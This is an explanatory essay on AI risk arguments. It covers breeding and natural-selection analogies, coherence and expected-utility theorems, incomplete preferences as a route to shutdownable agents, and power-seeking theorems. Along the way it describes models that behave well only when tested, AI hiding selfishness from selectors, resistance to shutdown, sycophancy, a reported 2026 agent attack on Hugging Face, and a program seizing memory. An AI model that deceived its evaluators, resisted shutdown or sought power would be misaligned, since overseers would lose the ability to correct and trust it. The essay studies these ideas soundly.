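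Breeding works much like training, because in both cases someone judges behaviour and the judgement determines what the next version is like. The comparison therefore gives good reason to expect that a trained model will mostly show the behaviour its developers select for, but less reassurance about the other traits that come with that behaviour.

Selection for one trait often changes others, as in the earlier example of deer that became thinner as they became faster. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* gives the example of potato breeders, who didn't understand the molecular basis of inheritance and sometimes produced poisonous varieties because a dormant gene had become active again. Pugs often struggle to breathe because breeders selected them for flat faces. Similarly, companies want people to enjoy using their language models, and a model trained to please may agree with a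 user's delusions instead of correcting them. A breeder can return to an earlier line and a developer can withdraw a model, but only if someone notices the problem and acts before the damage becomes permanent.

Some traits are hard for a breeder or developer to notice. Charles Darwin wrote that "man can act only on external and visible characters", while nature acts on every internal organ. Gradient descent reaches every parameter of a network, but it changes each one according to its effect on the score, so developers still cannot use it to target traits they cannot score. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 candidate models, of which 890 are harmless, 100 misbehave openly and 10 misbehave only when they are not being tested. Rejecting the 100 makes the group much safer, but the share of models that misbehave only when untested rises slightly, from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, and repeating the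 test will not lower it. A model that understands its situation might also work out what developers are looking for and play along, which dogs are unlikely to do with a breeder. Unlike Darwin's breeders, developers can look inside the network, although they can only partly interpret what they find.

Breeding can also leave old traits in place. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) observes that after thousands of years of domestication, cattle, sheep and pigs are far more docile than their wild ancestors but still fight for their lives at slaughter. He thinks developers should aim instead for something like the attitude of Douglas Adams's fictional cow, which wants to be eaten, so that an AI never resists being switched off. However, livestock are weak evidence that AI will resist, because they inherited their fear of death from wild animals, whereas a language model starts from random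 weights. If a model tries to preserve itself, the tendency must come from its training, perhaps from text written by people who want to live.

The critic who proposed the breeding comparison also admits that a superintelligent dog might be dangerous. It might love having an owner so much that it replaced humanity with beings who played with it more and looked after it better. Dogs could want something quite different from what people want and still get on with us under present conditions, where they depend on us for food and cannot make a better owner.

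### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes an argument that does not depend on any similarity between evolution and training. It concerns whole populations of AI systems, which companies build, copy, imitate and abandon. The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for evolution by natural selection, and Hendrycks argues that AI will meet all of them:

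- Variation: AI agents differ in their goals, knowledge and abilities.
- Retention: new agents resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse designs, data and code.
- Differential fitness: some kinds of agent spread more than others.

Things without genes can meet these conditions, as web browsers do. Users abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer for faster and safer browsers, and Microsoft then built a replacement on the same underlying technology as its rival, Google Chrome.

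Hendrycks then argues that selection will favour selfish agents. If most companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while a few tell theirs not to get caught, the less scrupulous agents will have more options. They will sometimes make more money, and other companies will copy them. Agents that are hard to switch off will also tend to stay in use longer. AI generations could be short, so traits that take thousands of years to spread among animals might spread very quickly among AI systems.

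Animals do sometimes help each other, but Hendrycks doubts that the usual reasons would lead AI systems to help people. Trading favours works only while both sides have something to offer, and people may have little to offer a much more capable AI. Animals also help their relatives. Biologists expect this when

*r* × *b* > *c*

where *r* is how closely the two animals are related, *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c* is the cost to the helper. An aunt shares a quarter of her niece's genes, so the benefit has to be more than four times the cost. Hendrycks argues that people and AI systems have so little in common that this kind of selection would never favour helping us, although it might well lead AI systems to favour one another.

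Hendrycks sees this as an improvement on older arguments, which often depend on a flaw in training that gives one powerful AI a strange goal. In one well-known example, an AI takes over the world to make paperclips. Hendrycks thinks such an AI would do badly against competitors that didn't have that goal. He thinks the danger comes from competition, which would continue even if some developers built perfectly safe systems.

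The paper argues that evolution "could" make the most influential AI agents selfish, but Hendrycks (2024), in slides also titled *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, claims that advanced AIs "will be selfish". This stronger conclusion does not follow, because one of the premises is still only that natural selection "may" be a dominant force in AI development.

### The reply from domestication

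The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered Hendrycks in *Philosophical Studies*. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs bred by humans do too. Dogs vary, they inherit traits, and some have more puppies than others. Yet breeders made most dogs gentle by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding. Lewontin's conditions apply regardless of who or what does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses this broad definition to show that selection will occur, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, which nobody directs.

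Suppose one AI agent in 100 is willing to break the law when doing so is profitable, and that such agents spread 10 per cent faster than the others in each generation. After 50 generations, they make up about 54 per cent of all agents. If fines and angry customers make them spread 10 per cent more slowly instead, they make up only about one agent in 19,000. Variation, retention and differential fitness are present in both cases, so we cannot predict the outcome from Lewontin's conditions alone.

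Boudry and Friederich mention other ways AI development differs from typical natural selection. Companies borrow ideas from competitors, so AI systems do not form separate lines of descent as most animals do. Engineers also make large changes deliberately, guided by some understanding of what will work. But they think the most important difference is who controls reproduction, which is also how biologists usually define domestication. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are still domesticated in this sense because people decide which ones to develop and release.

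Boudry and Friederich caution that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe. An army could select AI systems for killing, just as people have bred dogs to fight, but even an army would not want weapons that attacked their owners.

Hendrycks anticipated much of this. In an appendix, he argues that people who seem in control often have little real choice, because a company that selects for safety may lose to one that selects for performance. He concludes that if someone selects an AI to be more competitive, we can easily interpret this as natural selection. He adds that it may be too late to remove a harmful trait once people depend on the systems that have it.

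Boudry and Friederich respond that competition can make products safer. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines they do not trust and regulators enforce common standards. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to expensive legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although early critics expected competition to weaken its safety standards.

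These examples show that competition need not reward recklessness. Competition discourages it in aviation because everyone can see a plane crash, investigators can usually find the cause, and the airline suffers the consequences. AI systems have many more uses than planes, and their designers understand them less well. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge both differences, but argue that they make AI harder to control without creating any pressure towards selfishness. This is true of traits that buyers dislike and can detect, but less convincing for traits that buyers reward. Hendrycks's examples include AI systems that only appear useful, tell people what they want to hear, or make users emotionally dependent on them. Such traits can spread even when people make every decision about which AI to use.

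The two sides also mean different things by "selfish". Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. By this definition, even an AI that puts people out of work without knowing what a human being is counts as selfish. Boudry and Friederich are concerned with agents that want to survive regardless of what their designers want. They joke that, by a broad enough definition, the genes of cocker spaniels are cleverly using floppy ears to manipulate breeders. The objection is fair because evidence that addictive or flattering products spread supports Hendrycks's claim only in his own sense of the word. It does not show that competition will produce AI systems that seek power.

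### When selfish traits would spread

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one kind of situation. If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision, the copies varied, and they competed over many generations for things like money and computing time, selection would probably favour systems that fought to survive. They compare this to domestic animals going feral. Such competition could start with an accidental release, or someone could arrange it. They quote a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which an army shuts millions of robots inside a walled jungle and lets the winners use a factory to make more of their own kind.

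An AI might also try to escape domestication by hiding its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich object that this argument is close to circular, because an AI with no selfish aims has nothing to hide. For natural selection to produce the selfishness, each generation would have to be a little more selfish than the last without the designers noticing and correcting it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that. Their objection works against deception as an explanation of where selfishness comes from, but it does not show that developers could remove selfishness that arose in another way, such as through a flaw in training. They explicitly leave such cases aside.

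Boudry and Friederich also doubt that AI systems designing their own successors would bring back blind selection, since a very intelligent system would plan its improvements. This is plausible but not very reassuring, because selection can be deliberate without people controlling it. They wrote that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 on its own. AI systems now do much more of the work of building new models, though people still supervise them and decide what to release. The comparison with dogs becomes less reliable as people hand over more of those decisions.

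Working together brought Boudry and Friederich closer to agreement. Boudry had been much less worried about AI than Friederich, and he now takes evolutionary scenarios more seriously. Friederich became less worried that evolution would make AI selfish, but he still fears other kinds of disaster.

### Should people use fewer analogies?

Matthew Barnett thinks that replacing one comparison with another doesn't address the problem. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024), he complains that people constantly mistake analogies for arguments, and often intend them that way. His examples include comparisons of AI to an alien species, nuclear weapons and an engineered virus. He thinks each one gives readers the impression that someone has a detailed model of how AI will behave, when often nobody does.

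Barnett also objects to how people choose their analogies. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, once compared developing AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming at first but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why she did not choose a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee analogy shows that misaligned AI is logically possible, but sees no reason to think it is a better guide than the dog to what will probably happen. Nobody has ever met an alien, yet in his experience people in the AI-risk community object much less to comparisons with aliens than to comparisons with domesticated animals.

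Barnett accepts analogies as explanations, but he wants a fair sample of cases, including the inconvenient ones, before treating them as evidence.

Many readers disagreed, and some pointed out that newcomers need something concrete. A later collection, *analogy bank for ai safety*, describes some modest uses of analogies. Cigarettes can show a technology enthusiast that some inventions do more harm than good, and experiments that make viruses more dangerous can illustrate "dual-use" research. Neither example requires AI to resemble cigarettes or viruses in any other way.

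Other readers replied that optimists depend on analogies too. Pope and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, had argued that aligning an AI is much like raising a person, except that developers have full access to the AI's "brain". Barnett's own essay predicts that AIs will be "born directly into our society" and provide friendship to millions of people. One reader thought this sounded reassuring only because it made AI systems seem like children. Barnett answered that he had meant the passage as a description of what he expects, not as an argument, and added a paragraph to the essay to make this clear. But in 2025 he and his colleagues at Mechanize did use an analogy as part of their case, comparing training to growing up in a culture that condemns lending at interest.

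A related complaint was that Barnett called his picture a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends without offering a detailed model. An appeal to trends may rest on an unstated comparison, whereas readers can at least see what an open analogy assumes. This is a good reason to state comparisons openly, and people can do so while also arguing from what they know about AI itself, as Barnett demands.

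Some readers thought Barnett was wrong to ask whether AI is more like a chimpanzee or a retriever overall, because an analogy may be meant to explain only one particular thing. Physics textbooks, for example, compare electromagnetic fields with shaking strings even though fields are not made of string.

The most practical suggestion was to offer opposing analogies in pairs and explain where AI falls between them. The interview in which Cotra mentioned chimpanzees did something like this. The interviewer also raised the idea that AI is just a tool, and Cotra suggested Google Maps as an example. Barnett replied that Google Maps was too easy a target, because well-informed optimists do not think of AI that way.

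Barnett's own pair, the chimpanzee and the golden retriever, is more useful. One reader defended the chimpanzee analogy because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, and each took a long time. Barnett answered that hardly anyone breeds chimpanzees for good behaviour, whereas developers constantly select AI systems for it. A hand-raised chimpanzee and a retriever both grow up among people, but only the retriever's ancestors were selected over many generations for how they treated people. This suggests that a kind upbringing is not enough without that selection. People then need to find out whether training changes an AI model's motives, as breeding seems to have changed those of dogs, or only teaches it to behave well around people, as a young chimpanzee can learn to do.

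## The expected-utility maximiser

Some arguments about AI risk rely on the mathematics of rational choice rather than on biology. Their ideal-agent model is the expected-utility maximiser, which always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value on one fixed scale. Economists have used this model since the 1940s to study how people choose. Some writers on AI risk think an agent that chooses in any other way will suffer needless losses, so they expect very capable machines to fit the model much better than people do.

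### Utilities and axioms

If you win £10 when a fair coin lands heads and lose £4 when it lands tails, the bet's expected value in money is (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −4) = £3. Expected utility works the same way but replaces money with utility, a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s*) × *U*(*a*, *s*)

The sum covers every possible state of the world, *s*. *P*(*s*) is the probability the agent assigns to that state, and *U*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of the outcome if the agent takes action *a* in that state.

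Suppose you value a dry walk with your hands free at 10, a dry walk with an umbrella at 6 and a soaking at 0. If the chance of rain is 80 per cent, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of (0.2 × 10) + (0.8 × 0) = 2, which is less than 6, so you should take it. If the chance of rain is 20 per cent, leaving it at home has an expected utility of 8, so you should leave it.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices fit this formula, for some set of utilities, if and only if its preferences between "lotteries" satisfy four axioms. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each.

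- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a half chance of A to a half chance of B, when the other half of both lotteries is the same. The same goes for any other probability above zero.
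- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers B to some gambles between A and C, and prefers other gambles, with a high enough chance of A, to B.

Continuity makes it possible to measure utility. On a scale where the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0, an outcome B has a utility of 0.6 if the agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 40 per cent chance of the worst. Ten such numbers are enough to describe every choice the agent would make among the infinitely many lotteries over ten outcomes. The agent has to choose as if it were calculating expected utility, but it does not have to do the calculation.

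### From avoiding losses to maximising utility

The theorem describes agents that satisfy the axioms but gives no reason to expect an AI to be one of them. Steve Omohundro offered a reason in 2007 and 2008, arguing that systems that break the axioms have "vulnerabilities" that make them lose resources for nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed the argument with the example of someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a cent for the swap. A trader can exchange this person's apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana, and the banana for the original apple, collecting a cent each time. The person ends up with the same apple and three cents less. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

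The coherence argument generalises from cases like this:

1. If no utility function fits an agent's choices, the agent will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, which leaves it worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none.
2. A sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Therefore a sufficiently advanced AI will act as an expected-utility maximiser.

Writers on AI risk usually add that such an AI would gather resources and resist being switched off, which takes a further argument.

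The philosopher Elliott Thornley checked the theorems these writers cite and concluded that none establishes the first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve losses. Neither does a similar theorem by Leonard Savage, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. "Dutch book" arguments do involve guaranteed losses from a set of bets, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, so its preferences can still violate the axioms. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it shows that only expected-utility maximisers avoid dominated strategies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

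The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends all four axioms in a 2022 book, using money pumps or similar arguments. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so they fail if completeness does.

### An agent that cannot compare

Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. This is not trivial, because an agent that has to choose may pick an option without having a preference or being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will pick whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might be unable to say which matters more to them, and adding a dollar to the egg would not change that. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

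The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump that seems to show that gaps in an agent's preferences are costly. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but cannot rank B against either. It starts with A and knows it will get two offers.

1. Someone offers B in exchange for A. The agent does not prefer A, so it may accept, and it does.
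2. Someone offers A-minus in exchange for B. The agent does not prefer B, so it accepts again.

It now has the egg without the dollar, although it could have kept both.

Thornley proposes that the agent can prevent the loss by never taking an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. The agent gave up A and ranks A-minus below A, so under this rule it refuses the second trade and keeps the album. Refusing is consistent with its preferences, because it never preferred A-minus to B.

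The rule does not complete the agent's preferences either. Let B-plus be the album with a dollar. When the agent has to choose between the album and the egg alone, its choice depends on what it gave up earlier:

| What the agent turned down earlier | Its choice between B and A-minus |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Either |
| A (egg and dollar) | B |
| B-plus (album and dollar) | A-minus |

No fixed ranking of the egg and the album explains all three rows. If the agent preferred one of them, one of its choices in the last two rows would go against that preference. If it valued them equally, it would not have given up the egg and the dollar for the album alone.

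Thornley also proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the coming offers and it plans ahead. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. This would make the agent act against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, both options would be worse than X, and an agent that planned ahead would not have turned down X. An agent that did not know the coming offers might still lose out, but because of its ignorance, not the rule.

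An agent that follows Thornley's rule can therefore avoid losses without having complete preferences. We cannot infer from this whether AI systems will have complete preferences.

### Objections to the claim and the rule

Thornley summed up his case with the claim that there are no coherence theorems. In reply, one critic proved a coherence theorem about an agent that can name the amount it would pay to switch from any situation to any other. If the agent would pay to move from situation A to B, and from B to C, then it must demand payment to move from C back to A. Otherwise someone could take it through the three situations repeatedly and collect money each time.

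Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences, which is much less than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. The proof also assumes completeness, because it supposes that the agent can put a price on every switch. The critic thought it was unfair to expect a plain-English summary to list all of a theorem's assumptions, and added that people had already questioned whether an AI must have preferences at all. They ended up agreeing about the mathematics and disagreeing only about whether earlier writers had made a mistake. Even if those writers understood the completeness assumption, their readers could not have known that it needed a defence.

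John Wentworth and David Lorell, two alignment researchers, argued that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies. One can picture an agent with such preferences as a committee whose members each have a complete ranking and can veto any trade. Suppose the committee owns only the egg and could swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg and a dollar. The member who prefers eggs vetoes the first swap, so the committee never gets the dollar. Its members would do better by agreeing on both swaps in advance, and Wentworth and Lorell expected such agreements to make the committee's preferences complete. Thornley replied that the committee loses out only because its veto rule applies to each trade separately.

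Sami Petersen, an economics researcher, gave this reply a formal basis in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent compares whole plans. It discards any plan that it ranks below another available plan or below an alternative it had earlier, and picks freely among the rest. The committee would then never settle for the egg alone, because another plan ends with the egg and a dollar. Petersen proves that an agent following the rule neither accepts a sure loss nor misses a sure gain, even when chance affects the results. He also lists *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom* as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

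### Does the agent come to look complete?

Another objection is that an agent following such a rule might, after enough choices, behave exactly like an agent with complete preferences, because every option it turns down limits what it may choose later. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern. This matters because Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to build an AI that lets people switch it off. An AI that cannot rank being switched off against carrying on has no reason to give anything up to get either result. If its preferences became complete in practice, it could gain such a reason.

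For choices that the agent can foresee, Petersen answers with the example of a hungry, thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. The mule arbitrarily picks the hay and sets off. Anyone watching can now predict where it will end up, but this does not mean that it preferred the hay all along, since it could equally well have gone to the water.

Choices that the agent never imagined are harder, because it could not have included them in its original plan. Petersen proves limits on how much these choices can change the agent's behaviour. Some of its gaps may close, but only if new options appear. Even then, the number of options that the agent cannot compare with one another sets a permanent limit, and some gaps always remain. He leaves out cases that combine unimagined choices with chance events.

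A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule "frontloads all the trammelling". On this view, as soon as someone turns the AI on, it chooses between a plan that leads to its shutdown and one that doesn't, and then acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen's mule example does not fully answer this objection, because people who want a working off switch care about what the AI does after it has started on a plan. A defender could reply that plans are conditional, so a single plan can cover both the case where someone presses the button and the case where nobody does. That is correct, but the AI is then safe only if it starts with suitable plans, and a proof that it avoids losses does not guarantee that it will.

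Another critic argued that anyone who could build an agent with incomplete preferences and a special rule could build one with complete preferences at least as easily, and that the second agent would often be simpler. This claim is about what developers and training are likely to produce, which neither Thornley's proof nor Petersen's covers.

### Any behaviour maximises something

An AI that satisfied all four axioms could still be harmless. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, shows that a utility function exists for any behaviour whatever. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* an action. Then define

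*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the agent would in fact do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise

A utility function can give an agent the maximum score of 1 at every step for doing what it was going to do anyway. Even a robot that twitches at random maximises a function of this kind.

The same method can explain why someone paid three cents to get an apple back. Perhaps they wanted a cherry at noon, a banana at one o'clock and an apple at two. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not fallen for a money pump either, because they wanted the trip.

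We therefore cannot tell whether an AI will take over the world or twitch on the floor just from knowing that it maximises some utility function. Shah illustrates this with an imagined world without chance, in which an AI could predict everything. Most of the axioms would then have nothing to apply to, leaving only the requirement of consistent rankings. He finds it implausible that consistent rankings alone could make an AI dangerous.

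Some readers objected that Yudkowsky had always meant preferences about states of the world, such as who owns which fruit, not whole histories. Shah agreed that Yudkowsky probably meant this. But the theorem allows either kind of preference, so anyone who excludes preferences about histories has added an assumption and needs to defend it.

Yudkowsky replies that training will exclude such preferences, because reinforcement learning that scores results will penalise an AI for going round in circles, just as natural selection penalised animals for it. He cites the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out in 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which he thinks succeeded because training had removed such useless preferences. The attack is good evidence that trained agents can work towards a result over many steps. It does not show that they had complete preferences, since Petersen's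 agent could have pursued the same result without them.

One of Shah's defenders answered that the risk argument makes two claims: that the AI cares about results, and that such an AI will be dangerous if it pursues them very competently. Yudkowsky's point about training supports the first claim, but the theorem does not. The defender asked readers to imagine a pretend stock market run by teenagers who don't care about their pretend money and only want prices to show funny numbers. They would leave easy profits everywhere. Someone replied that these teenagers would soon run out of money, and that players who traded consistently would then dominate the market. This reply is plausible, but it relies on competition for money, not on the logic of preference.

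Shah never denied that companies might deliberately build AI systems that pursue goals. He later wrote that he was more inclined to expect powerful goal-pursuing systems, because he now thought large-scale reinforcement learning was more likely to lead to AGI.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that a system worth modelling as a maximiser will probably seem goal-directed. The twitching robot's utility function is only a list of its twitches, so it predicts nothing beyond them. By contrast, assuming that a chess program wants to win helps predict its moves in positions nobody has seen before. This suggests testing whether a simple utility function fitted to some of a system's choices predicts the others, which researchers have begun to do with language models.

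### Coherence as a pressure

Shah's argument concerns what is logically possible. Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that likelihood matters more. Coherence could make dangerous behaviour more probable without ruling out any other behaviour.

She also argues that behaviour that looks coherent from the outside may come from conflicting preferences. She imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree on whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second couple will probably settle their argument and drive off.

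Grace then describes an AI assistant that buys you a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing that you will go only in the evenings. You now pay $6 a week for less than the $5 membership gave you. If the assistant really wants you to have both money and gym access, but weighs them differently each time, it has a reason to change, even though an outsider could invent a utility function that ranks this sequence highest. Its makers also have a reason to redesign it, and less wasteful competitors may win customers.

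Grace expects such changes to produce a more consistent version of the same agent. If an agent sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen, it will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is unlikely to start caring about riding dolphins, or about one particular sequence of trades. An agent that stops working against itself also has more effect on the world, just as a company gets more done if it does not keep replacing its chief executive with someone who reverses the last one's policies. Grace concludes that pressure towards coherence is probably also pressure towards pursuing goals, and so at least weakly towards danger.

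She does not claim to know how strong the pressure is. Hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent, and the Allais paradox shows one way they still fail. Many people would take $1 million for certain over a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from each option, so these choices break the independence axiom.

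Shah replied that Grace's argument works if we assume that an agent cares about fairly simple things, but that this already assumes most of what he meant by goal-directedness. His reply is fair logically, but developers do train AI systems on simple measures such as points and completed tasks, so Grace's assumption is reasonable for many of these systems. Her argument is less informative about a system that has habits but nothing like preferences.

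### Three ways the argument can fail

The philosopher Adam Bales divided the coherence argument into three premises and rejected all three, but he drew a weaker, more useful claim from each.

According to the first premise, an agent that breaks any of the four axioms can be led into a guaranteed loss. Bales points out that no one has shown this for continuity. An agent that breaks continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of some terrible outcome, and do the same for a risk of one in a billion, or any smaller risk. This may be strange, but the agent gets a lower risk for its penny. Bales suggests treating continuity as a simplifying assumption, or using one of the formal models that do without it. He disagrees with Thornley about completeness, and suspects that the money pump succeeds when the aim is only to model how an AI behaves, but he does not argue this in detail.

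The next premise is that advanced AI will avoid such losses. Bales doubts that avoiding them is always worth the trouble. Consider a company board with three members:

- Alice prefers Z to X and X to Y.
- Bob prefers X to Y and Y to Z.
- Carol prefers Y to Z and Z to X.

A company's board can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X in majority votes, even though each member's preferences are consistent. Many companies still decide by majority vote despite fierce competition, so this inconsistency presumably does them little harm.

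A money pump harms an agent only if someone knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and owns the right goods. A swindler can also lie, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against lies. Developers might therefore gain more by teaching an AI about finance than by removing its last inconsistency. Bales concludes that we should expect pressure towards consistency mainly in situations that an AI often meets, or where people are likely to exploit it. This is close to Grace's view, with more attention to the drawbacks.

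The remaining premise is that knowing an AI maximises expected utility would help us predict its behaviour. Bales rejects this for the reason Shah gives, that any behaviour fits some utility function. We could repair the premise by narrowing down the utility functions an AI might plausibly have, for example by studying current training methods or by arguing that successful agents tend to have simple goals. But our predictions would then depend mostly on what we know about the AI's goals. Bales recommends using several models together, including game theory and less formal ideas about goals, and expects all of them to be limited.

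### What the ideal leaves out

The formula for expected utility has a term for every possible state of the world. Twenty yes-or-no facts combine into about a million states, and 300 give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Some researchers argue that no real system could act as if it had done the whole calculation, because behaving that way would amount to solving an intractable problem. Bales thinks this goes too far, because an agent can divide the world into fewer, broader states or approximate the answer. But a real AI will then depart from the ideal in ways that depend on its shortcuts and that the theorem does not describe.

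The formula also separates the agent from the world it acts on. A real AI runs on a computer inside that world. People can alter it, its thinking uses memory and electricity, and any model it has of the world must fit into a small part of that world. Shah's readers discussed what this could mean for a chess program. One noted that no chess program had been seen shutting down other software to get more computing power, and doubted any theory that could not explain why.

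Another reader described how it might happen by accident. A program that considers very many moves early in a game could fill the computer's memory. The operating system might then close other programs to free memory, which would let the chess program search further and play better. Training could reinforce this behaviour even if the program modelled only chess. The reader compared this hypothetical case to a real one, in which an evolved noughts-and-crosses program learned to make the board so large that its opponents crashed. A utility function over chess positions would not reveal either problem, so the ideal's omissions can lead people to underestimate dangers as well as exaggerate them.

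The model also assumes that an agent's utility function stays fixed. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* argues that no human or animal is coherent in this strong sense, that deep learning is unlikely to produce an AI that is, and that focusing on such agents has held back AI safety research. The claim about humans is hard to dispute, but it is not very reassuring if, as Grace remarked, humans are already close enough to the ideal to be alarming.

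### Is there a better model?

Yudkowsky defends expected utility by describing many different theorems as spotlights on the same mathematical structure, and says that its academic rivals have no comparable support. Thornley's review weakens this defence, because several of those theorems concern only beliefs and others assume completeness.

One reader accepted Shah's logic but defended the model more modestly. The reader argued that agents that pursue a single goal with perfect consistency are the simplest case, and that researchers may need to understand them before messier ones, as chemists need to understand atoms before molecules. The reader also thought von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumptions were not good enough for studying how agents pursue goals, and wanted researchers to look for better ones.

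Mathematicians also have models that drop continuity, or both continuity and completeness, and Petersen's agent has a precise decision rule. These models allow more kinds of behaviour, so they usually predict less. The maximiser remains the simplest formal model of an agent that pursues a goal, which is a good reason to start with it.

Researchers can then check whether a conclusion still holds when they relax the model. The prediction that a capable AI will not pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it started still holds, because Petersen's agent avoids such losses too. The prediction that an AI will resist being switched off may not. An AI with complete preferences will prefer either being switched off or staying on, unless it values them exactly equally, but an AI with a preferential gap between them may have no reason to interfere. Anyone who predicts resistance from the maximiser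 model therefore needs a separate reason to think that training will produce an AI that can rank the two.

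## Theorems about power-seeking by optimal agents

Knowing that an AI maximises expected utility does not tell us what its goal is. Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that we could still predict some of its behaviour, because some things are useful for almost any goal. An AI with the goal of curing malaria and one with the goal of calculating digits of π will both achieve more if they stay switched on and have more computers. Writers on AI risk call this idea instrumental convergence.

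Bostrom's best-known illustration, from 2003, is the paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It isn't hostile to people, but it would make fewer paperclips if they switched it off or changed its goal, and they use matter that could become paperclips. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined a similar machine that turns the whole planet into computing hardware to prove a mathematical conjecture.

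In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow lists the five means that Bostrom thought most goals would share: surviving, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Gallow points out that Bostrom doesn't distinguish the claim that something is useful to have from the claim that it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow with his own aims, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take time he would rather spend on other things and might well fail. Forecasting what an AI will do depends on the second claim, which is harder to establish.

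### A dead end and a junction

Alex Turner tried to formalize instrumental convergence mathematically before he became a critic of arguments based on it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. It consists of a fixed set of states, the actions available in each one, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

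Imagine a robot at a fork. The left path leads to a single end state, A, where the robot stays for ever. The right path leads to a junction, from which it can go to B, C or D and stay there. The robot is perfectly patient, so it cares only about the value of the state where it ends up. If the four end states get independent random values from one continuous distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest value, so

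*P*(junction) = *P*(B, C or D has the highest value) = 3/4

Three of the four candidate states are on the right, and the robot turns right whenever the state with the highest value is one of them. It assigns no value to having options for their own sake.

The theorem applies to any set of values, random or not, and considers all the ways of assigning them to the states. For example, there are 24 ways to assign the values 9, 7, 4 and 2 to the four end states. The 9 goes to A in six of them and to B, C or D in the other 18. The proof shows that if an assignment makes the left path best, swapping the values of A and B produces one that makes the right path best, so the left path is best in at most half the assignments. The same reasoning works whenever the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other. When Turner and colleagues write that an action is optimal for "most" reward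 functions, they mean that it is best under at least as many of these assignments as the alternative is.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's power in a state as the value of the best outcome it can reach from there, averaged over many reward functions. Suppose a robot can reach only one outcome from state A but three from a junction. If each outcome's value is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the robot's power is 0.5 at A and 0.75 at the junction.

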